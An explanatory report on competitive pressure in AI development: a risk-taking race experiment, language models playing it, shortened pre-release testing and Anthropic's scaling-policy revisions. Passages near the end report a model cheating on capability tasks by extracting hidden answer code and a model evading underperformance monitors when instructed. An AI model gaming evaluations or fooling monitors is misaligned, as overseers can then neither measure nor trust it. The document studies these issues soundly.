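Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions, from the second round onwards, by 338 people in 172 pairs. In those rounds, people chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60%, and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. The difference is negligible and in the opposite direction from what the researchers predicted.

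Before the race, each person picked one of six gambles as a measure of their appetite for risk. The gambles ranged from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

The 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than either other group in a simple comparison. But 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and other personal characteristics and account for the links between partners' decisions. A low risk may have encouraged Unsafe choices, but this comparison can't establish that it did.

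### Copying a rival and falling behind

The clearest exploratory result is that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the most detailed regression, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent chose Unsafe as after the opponent chose Safe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). With those odds, a 50% chance after a Safe choice would become about 65% after an Unsafe one. This estimate applies to a player who had just chosen Safe and whose position in the race was average. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later, but in the same regression that link falls just short of statistical significance.

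Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) observed something similar in repeated tournaments, where the winner's decision in one round strongly affected how much risk competitors took in the next. When they stopped telling players what the winner had done, players took less risk. This supports the idea that people respond to what they see a rival do.

The evidence on race position is less consistent. The table below shows how each extra step ahead changed the log-odds of an Unsafe choice in five versions of the analysis. A negative number means that players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often than players who were behind.

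| Statistical model | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Each influence has the same effect in every situation | +0.106 | about 0.06 |
| The same, adjusting for the first-round choice | +0.065 | about 0.33 |
| The effect of position depends on both players' last choices | −0.238 | 0.113 |
| The same, adjusting for the first-round choice | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| The preregistered type of model, which also gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe choices | −0.286 | 0.064 |

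Only one of the five results is significant at the 5% level. The three negative coefficients also apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate in the fourth model becomes positive, at +0.17 if the opponent had chosen Safe and +0.21 if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. In those cases, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

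The rules may explain part of this. Unsafe choices move a player ahead, so the leaders in any round will include many people who choose Unsafe whatever their position. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by both original researchers, found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Having so many of these people in the lead could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind.

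An experimenter can avoid the problem by giving one player a head start. Nieken and Sliwka did this in an earlier contest experiment, and the players who were behind tended to take more risk, according to *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024). Falling behind may therefore plausibly encourage risk, but the AI race experiment supports this only weakly. The evidence for copying is stronger, although it also narrowly misses significance in the preregistered type of model (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their coefficients describe associations and don't isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

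They also tried to explain the choices with an evolutionary model in which players imitate strategies that pay well. When players strongly favour imitating the better-paid strategies, the model predicts Unsafe choices 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People's behaviour varied far less. The model fits that behaviour best when payoffs have very little influence on whom players imitate, so it offers limited support for the view that people were following a winning strategy.

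### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often (17% of the time), followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%), then OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano (54%). People chose it 56% of the time. Three Google models, Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, chose it between 73% and 83% of the time.

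The models also differed in how they responded to risk. These are the shares of Unsafe choices over the whole race for five of them, with the human figures from round two onwards:

| Player | 90% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 10% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.4% | 55.8% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 14.5% | 15.1% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 56.7% | 49.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 53.9% | 72.3% | 100.0% |
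| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 69.9% | 80.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 62.6% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

Claude Opus 5 made the sharpest distinction. It chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%.

GPT-5.4-nano closely resembles people on these averages, but similar averages can come from different behaviour. Pham and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the state of the race. The opponent's last choice was by far the best predictor for people, with 48% of the predictive weight, but it had only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people in this respect, at 51%, even though it chose Unsafe much less often.

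People also varied more among themselves. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns. All eleven appeared among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

A short instruction could outweigh all of this. The researchers told some models how their company's executive felt about risk, on a six-level scale from cautious to fond of risk. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk had made almost no difference.

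It's also unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the other seven models, which may well do better. For now, though, language models seem a poor substitute for human players in research on racing.

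Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, also played in groups of three, four and five. Armstrong's model predicts more risk with more teams, but neither GPT model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the groups grew. GPT-5-nano's rate rose from 16% to 27%, then fell to 22%, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. The payments also changed with group size, so this is a poor test of the prediction.

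### How far the results apply to companies

Every pair in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment raced for the same prize. The experiment had no group without a rival, so it can't show that competition made anyone less careful. Some people may have chosen Unsafe because it paid more in each round, or because they enjoyed the gamble.

Embrey and colleagues did include such a comparison in their contest experiment with 240 students. Each student watched the value of a project move up and down at random, with a tendency to fall, and decided when to stop it. In the contest, the student who stopped at the higher value won a prize. In the version without a rival, a higher value simply gave a better chance of winning the prize, so the best choice was to stop at once. Many students let the project run anyway:

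| How fast the value tended to fall | Let it run against a rival | Let it run without a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 95.5% | 94.8% |
| Moderately | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| Quickly | 26.2% | 36.2% |

If Embrey and colleagues had run only the contest, they might have blamed the rivalry for nearly all of this risk-taking. The same mistake is possible with the AI race experiment.

Other experiments suggest that stronger competition does increase risk-taking. Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared contests of two and eight players and also varied how much a better performance improved the chance of winning. Players were especially prone to take more risk in eight-player contests where performance had a larger effect on that chance. Eriksen and Kvaloy likewise found that people took less risk in tournaments with fewer contestants.

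The small stakes are another limitation. Participants in the AI race received £2 for taking part and a bonus of at most £5, while an AI company may be risking its survival. But professionals also respond to their rank. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), Genakos and Pagliero found that people competing for large rewards took greater risks when they were just behind the leaders. An earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, identifies the competitors as weightlifters, who had to announce in advance how much they would try to lift. Risk-taking increased down to sixth place, then fell towards the bottom. In *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (2018), Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel found that rankings alone led underperforming finance professionals, but not students, to take more risk. An experiment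 with small stakes and amateur players may therefore understate the effect of falling behind. However, a company makes its decisions through managers, lawyers and safety staff, and none of these experiments represents them.

A more fundamental difference is the kind of risk. In the AI race experiment, a setback hurts only the player who suffers it, and a player who finishes behind can't suffer one, so Anna could take risks without being hurt as long as she stayed behind. A company that is behind in the real race can still release a dangerous model, and the harm may fall on its rivals and the public. The experiment provides no evidence about whether people hold back when a disaster would hurt everyone.

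Participants also saw their exact risk on the screen, whereas AI companies have to estimate theirs. Participants are therefore unlikely to have acted out of misplaced trust in a protection, but this also means the experiment leaves out one of the main mistakes a company in a hurry could make.

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure and encouraging cooperation. The copying result gives some support to measures that assure companies their rivals are being careful. But the researchers didn't vary the competitive pressure, so they haven't tested whether reducing it would work. The project behind the experiment, Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, also aims to study penalties for unsafe choices, rewards for safe ones and safety agreements between players.

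## Less time for safety tests before release

If competition shrinks safety margins, one likely result is that developers spend less time testing each model before release.

### Testing periods since GPT-4

Most of the published numbers are about outside specialists who get access to a model before its release. These specialists include METR, a research organisation that measures how well models handle long software and research tasks, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, also test models.

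The figures below come mainly from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 compiled this list from public documents, and a person spot-checked it. The six months for GPT-4 and the shortest period for o3 come from an April 2025 Financial Times report.

| Model and release date | Time for testing | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | Financial Times |
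| | Recruitment of outside experts began about seven months before release | OpenAI |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | "A number of weeks" | Google |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About two and a half months | Inferred from OpenAI's dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days for METR | METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days for METR | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | About a week for METR | METR |
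| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | Unnamed people, through the Financial Times |
| | 15 days | OpenAI |
| | Three weeks for METR | METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks for METR | METR and OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Access for UK AISI seven days before release | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks for METR | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days for UK AISI | Anthropic |
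| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days for UK AISI, a week for US CAISI | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days for SecureBio | OpenAI |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o had the longest testing periods, and most later models had between one and three weeks. But the decline wasn't steady, because METR had six days with o1-preview, a week with GPT-4.5 and about three weeks with o3 and GPT-5. Its time therefore grew during the period in which the Financial Times reported cuts. The early figures also describe a different kind of testing. OpenAI's experts probed successive unfinished versions of GPT-4o over several months, while METR ran a specific set of measurements.

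Testers can also need a lot of time after getting access to a model before they can do useful work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days are appropriate for most risks and test methods. Among the recent models in the table, only GPT-5 comes close. METR received access to it four weeks before release.

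Testers were still complaining about having too little time in 2026. In January, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators often get limited time, access and information, which can make their work less rigorous. In July, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that some testers had days where they used to have weeks.

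OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released that month, had an extra delay. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners on 26 June. The public got the model on 9 July. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #77* that the preview was meant to allow time for capability assessments. The 13-day delay is weak evidence of how long OpenAI would have waited on its own, because the government requested it.

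### What the Financial Times reported

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, which one current tester called "reckless". OpenAI was also devoting fewer resources to testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

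A tester said some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI’s Safety Gamble*. A week of the same work would have missed them, which suggests why testing time might matter.

The newspaper's sources also described tests that OpenAI had not run on its newer models. A developer can test how far a model could help with a biological weapon by fine-tuning a copy, which means training it further on specialist material. This gives a better idea of what a determined misuser could get out of the model, but it requires special data and outside experts. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, published by The Decoder, reports that OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example,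 gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI dropped its written commitment to test fine-tuned models that same month. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told CyberScoop that people could disagree about whether these tests were needed, but that OpenAI should have been clearer about backing away from them.

At least one tester had more than days, as METR had about three weeks with o3 and the smaller o4-mini. But METR publicly made a similar complaint, which supports part of what the unnamed people said. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that it had tested the models in a relatively short time, with only simple supporting software, and that it expected more effort to bring out higher performance.

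The evidence about OpenAI's motive is weaker. According to The Decoder, sources said the company wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. That fits the first claim, that competition reduces precautions, but testers who know how much time they have may only be guessing at the reason.

### Whether the tested version was the released one

Outside testers often receive a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training is finished. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that this was bad practice. OpenAI responded that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

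OpenAI ran some safety tests for its December 2024 model, o1, on a near-final checkpoint and others on the version it released. *Scope of testing*, a copy of part of the company's safety report, lists the later changes as better formatting and better instruction following. OpenAI considered these changes small and judged that the earlier results still applied. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* disputes this, arguing that much of the report didn't describe the released model and that o1's scores on many of the dangerous-capability tests were implausibly low.

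Better instruction following may make a model easier to misuse. When the security company SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 in about 1,000 simulated scenarios after its release in April 2025, it found the model more likely than GPT-4o to permit deliberate misuse. According to AI News, SplxAI thought the cause might be GPT-4.1's greater sensitivity to explicit instructions. This doesn't show that o1 became less safe, because GPT-4.1 is a different model, but it is a reason to repeat safety tests after a model gets better at following instructions.

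Practice has varied since then. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, while OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6.

### OpenAI's reply, and how to check it

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied to the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient, that no common standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and disclosed its methods.

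If automation explains the shorter testing periods, today's tests should find in days what people once found in months. OpenAI could run a week of automated tests on the original GPT-4 and count how many of its known dangers they reveal. This would overstate how well the new tests work if their designers had learned from GPT-4's failures, so problems that users later found in other models would be a fairer test. The claim about near-final versions is easier to check. OpenAI could run the same dangerous-capability tests on the checkpoint and the released model and publish both sets of scores.

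A developer can also predict a model's failures before release and compare the predictions with what happens afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one such method. The company took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the replies. It predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. However, OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much.

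Even accurate forecasts of this kind would mostly cover common failures. If a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. Testers have to search deliberately for rare catastrophes.

Release schedules would help to show whether haste caused the cuts. If managers set a launch date before testers have planned their work, and keep it when a test goes badly, the tests probably have little influence on the decision to release. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had held back a new model and that GPT-6.1 was likely to be late. OpenAI could evidently accept a delay despite competition, but one postponement in 2026 can't show how it made decisions in early 2025.

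The complaint was that OpenAI hadn't run the fine-tuning test on its newer models at all. A faster method can shorten a test, but it doesn't explain why the results are missing. To justify omitting the test, OpenAI would need to show that another one measured the same danger equally well.

### Models released before their safety reports

Most leading developers publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, when they release a model. In 2025 several reports were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published its model card about three weeks later. The company told the news site TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety and considered the release experimental.

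xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. OpenAI never issued a system card for GPT-4.1, a gap that EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* lists among signs of shortened safety work. OpenAI's explanation was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

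A late report doesn't prove that the tests were short, because a company may finish its tests before the launch and write them up later. But the public then has to take the company's word about the testing during the weeks when a new model attracts the most users. The companies' explanations also leave room for judgement, because a developer in a hurry can put off the report by calling a release experimental or a model less than frontier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in City AM that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

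### Why days are a poor measure of safety

Suppose people testing a model by hand have a 1% chance each day of finding a particular flaw. They have an 84% chance of finding it within 180 days, but only a 7% chance within seven. If automated tools make 25 times as many attempts a day, seven days of testing gives an 83% chance, almost the same as 180 days by hand. But if the tools never try the kind of attack that would expose the flaw, they won't find it however long they run.

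The number of days spent on automated testing can be an almost meaningless measure of how much testing was done, because it depends on how many chips run at once. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, counted in Nvidia A100 chips, to search automatically for ways to defeat the safeguards on GPT-5.6. That would take one chip about 80 years and 10,000 chips about three days. The company also planned to continue the search after release, so a count of days before launch leaves out part of the testing.

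Other work, such as laboratory trials and the design of new tests, is harder to speed up. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to compete with governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Testers given the same number of days may also have very different access to the model. Axios found that outside researchers often share a single connection with capped usage. For GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning and gave it a second version with fewer restrictions.

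Even so, METR couldn't get a reliable measurement. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. METR (2026) obtained very different results depending on how it treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
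|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI capabilities. More time might have let METR design tasks that were harder to cheat on, but running the same tasks for another month would not have settled the question.

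A model that deliberately underperforms on tests would cause a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, could evade even monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance when OpenAI instructed it to do badly without being caught. This doesn't show that the model underperforms without being told to. But if a model did, a longer test might only produce more misleading scores.

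Models also change faster than they did in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, updated two smaller GPT-6 models on 7 October, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A six-month test that began on Astra's release date would end in March 2027, months after its successor appeared. Shorter tests may be enough if each version differs little from the last, because most earlier results still apply. Robert Trager, a researcher in AI governance, made this point to Fortune (2025) but doubted that OpenAI's successive systems were similar enough. Astra supports that doubt. It was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, so test results for GPT-5.6, which was below that level, could not have established that Astra was safe.

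Some of the danger also comes before release. Staff may use a powerful model for weeks before outsiders can, and a model can cause harm during a test, as one of OpenAI's did in July 2026. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends testing earlier instead of adding more tests just before launch. At a minimum, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before a model is widely used inside the company. OpenAI has moved in this direction by requiring Astra to pass tests of its behaviour and go through an initial period of restricted use before it became broadly available to staff as a coding agent. A developer that does this might shorten the final round of tests and still be more careful overall.

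One advantage of measuring safety testing in days is that outsiders can count them. Adler proposed a minimum testing period in April 2025 so that careful companies would not fall behind. The reasoning resembles Gan's common rule, under which a delay puts a company at less of a disadvantage because its rivals wait too. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) suggested a legal minimum wait before a company may use a new version internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because problems that involve long tasks, memory or large groups of models take longer to appear. An auditor would record a digital fingerprint of the model at the start, which would prevent the company from testing one version and using another. Training could continue during the wait, and several versions could wait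 at once, so the rule would delay each model without necessarily making new models less frequent.

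## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever it didn't have the required protections ready. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, giving competition as its main justification.

### The 2023 policy

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework that any company published. Anthropic modelled it loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, had a capability threshold and a list of protections that a model past that threshold would need. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early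 signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

Some protections had to be ready before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, because a thief could misuse a dangerous model that the company had never released. Anthropic promised security good enough that hackers without state backing would probably fail to steal the weights, and even a state would have to spend heavily to steal them. Before release, leading experts would also have to try to get seriously dangerous help from the model, and fail. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least dozens of hours for each topic.

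The policy had a built-in safety margin. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It aimed to set its warning tests to go off at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began. Suppose the danger began at 600 units and the warning at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would face its next test at 396, still short of 600.

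Anthropic promised to pause training and investigate if a model triggered a warning test before the protections were ready. It would not resume training a model close to the next level until the protections for that level were in place. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights, and its leaders would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

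### Exceptions for careless rivals

In 2023 Anthropic said that when it judged how much danger a model added, it would leave other companies' language models out of the comparison. The fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Its stated reason was to avoid a race to the bottom.

The promise to pause allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI could help with the defence. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as possible.

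Version 2.0 of October 2024 widened the exception. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could now lower its protections if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and a catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. In return, Anthropic would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

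In the same version, Anthropic loosened the safety margin by replacing the sixfold buffer with more general requirements and allowing six months instead of three between some tests. It explained that the shorter interval had forced staff to run tests often when they could have been improving them. A comparison of the two versions on the Effective Altruism Forum, under *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, notes that the first version's containment measures were supposed to cover a model copying itself out of the company as well as theft by people, although self-copying hardly mattered at ASL-3. The second version dealt only with security.

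OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

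| Policy | What a rival has to do | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Bring the world close to catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent protections | Lower its protections and press for regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable protections | Adjust its requirements, after checks and a public announcement |
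| Anthropic, February 2026 | Remain a close competitor without strong protections | Continue without the stronger protections it recommends to the industry |

OpenAI's condition is easier to check than Anthropic's of 2024, because outsiders can see a release but not a model in training. A company that wanted an excuse could more easily persuade itself that a rival was "about to" pass a threshold than that the rival had already released a dangerous model. But both clauses let one careless developer lower the standards of several careful ones. If five companies adopt such a clause and a sixth releases a dangerous model, all five may relax their rules.

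### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the precautions the company plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, including filters, access controls and security, for models that could help someone with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For models that could help experts create new and far deadlier weapons, it promised protections at least as strong, applied to more kinds of request. Such models would probably also need much stronger security, designed to stop theft by states. That security was a commitment in the previous version of the policy, but Anthropic moved it into the recommendations.

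Anthropic also dropped other future requirements. It no longer promised to write a full safety argument before relying on a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. It stopped specifying protections two levels ahead because it had decided that such lists were too rigid. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks covered, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this.

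In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that posed significant extra risks. It would also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it said were "not hard commitments", and grade its own progress toward them. If it ever justified going ahead by arguing that its rivals' models were dangerous anyway, it would have to describe how its own models and protections compared with theirs. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, would then have to approve the report.

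Three further promises depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.
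- If one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" originally described a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Suppose Anthropic had such a model and two close rivals, one careful and one careless. The careless rival alone would release Anthropic from both of its promises to delay, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would have strong protections.

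Under these promises, Anthropic's caution depends on the size of its lead, as the leader's does in Armstrong's model. The promises also require evidence that may be hard to get, because companies keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### Four revisions by July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy again in April, May and July, but none of the changes restored the 2023 promise. The changes are listed in the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July.

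Version 3.1, in early April, came nearest to restoring the promise to pause. Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations its promises didn't cover. It described the addition as mostly a clarification, and the wording left the decision entirely to the company. Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses it if it can replace experts so scarce that there might be only a few hundred in the world.

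In version 3.4, Anthropic reduced the number of people entitled to see unredacted Risk Reports. It had promised to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance, but now committed only to showing them to at least 200 employees and giving other cleared staff a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

It also changed the threshold for automated AI research again. One way to cross it is for progress to double because AI is doing the research, and Anthropic clarified that the actual pace has to double. If progress would have halved without AI tools, and the tools keep it at its old speed, they have doubled what researchers would otherwise achieve, but the model doesn't cross the threshold. The two promises to delay apply only to models beyond this threshold, so a definition that takes longer to meet also postpones the promises.

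The threshold was understandably hard to define, because Anthropic was trying to identify the start of a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, and nobody has observed such a period. But Anthropic used three definitions in less than five months, and outsiders can't easily hold a company to a threshold that keeps changing.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's central argument was that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Its old policy had aimed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did. Anthropic now argued that the public should care about the total risk from all developers, which a lone pause might increase. It admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was changing the promise before a rival's conduct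 had tested it.

Anthropic gave further reasons when it announced the new version. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other developers to act. Instead, models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them. Anthropic applied the stronger protections anyway, as a precaution, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for making other developers do the same.

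Some later protections also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Governments had acted slowly. Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States.

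Anthropic could have kept its promise and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it rejected this as against the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic also wanted to remove the incentive the old rule gave it not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. Williams and Freund add that if the company had kept the promise and planned to use the exception for careless rivals, it would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small, even when it wasn't.

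Version 3.0 makes it easier for Anthropic to admit a danger, because doing so no longer necessarily means stopping work. That is an improvement only if somebody acts on what the company admits. The new rule also gives Anthropic a reason to think that its lead is small and its competitors are careless, because it has to delay when it is clearly ahead or when all its competitors are careful.

### GovAI's analysis and the charge of a broken promise

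Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, at first reacted negatively. They thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also thought a real pause would have been a more credible warning to the world than a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead.

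They were less worried than some critics, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. After a closer look, they became more positive because current protections remained in place, the new reports would cover internal models, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness. They argued that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if the problem really is collective action, and that it could have promised a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals without giving up much. They also noted that the company still mostly judges its own work. Version 3.0 required outside review only for a highly capable model whose report had significant redactions.

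The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it broke the old rule, but argued that it had still broken promises people had relied on. His best evidence is what Anthropic employees said. When a critic complained that the 2023 policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and scolded the critic for not reading the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

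Hubinger later defended himself by saying he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, and had not said they would never move. Some outsiders had also read the policy that way. Well before version 3.0, a reviewer of the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* wrote that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly.

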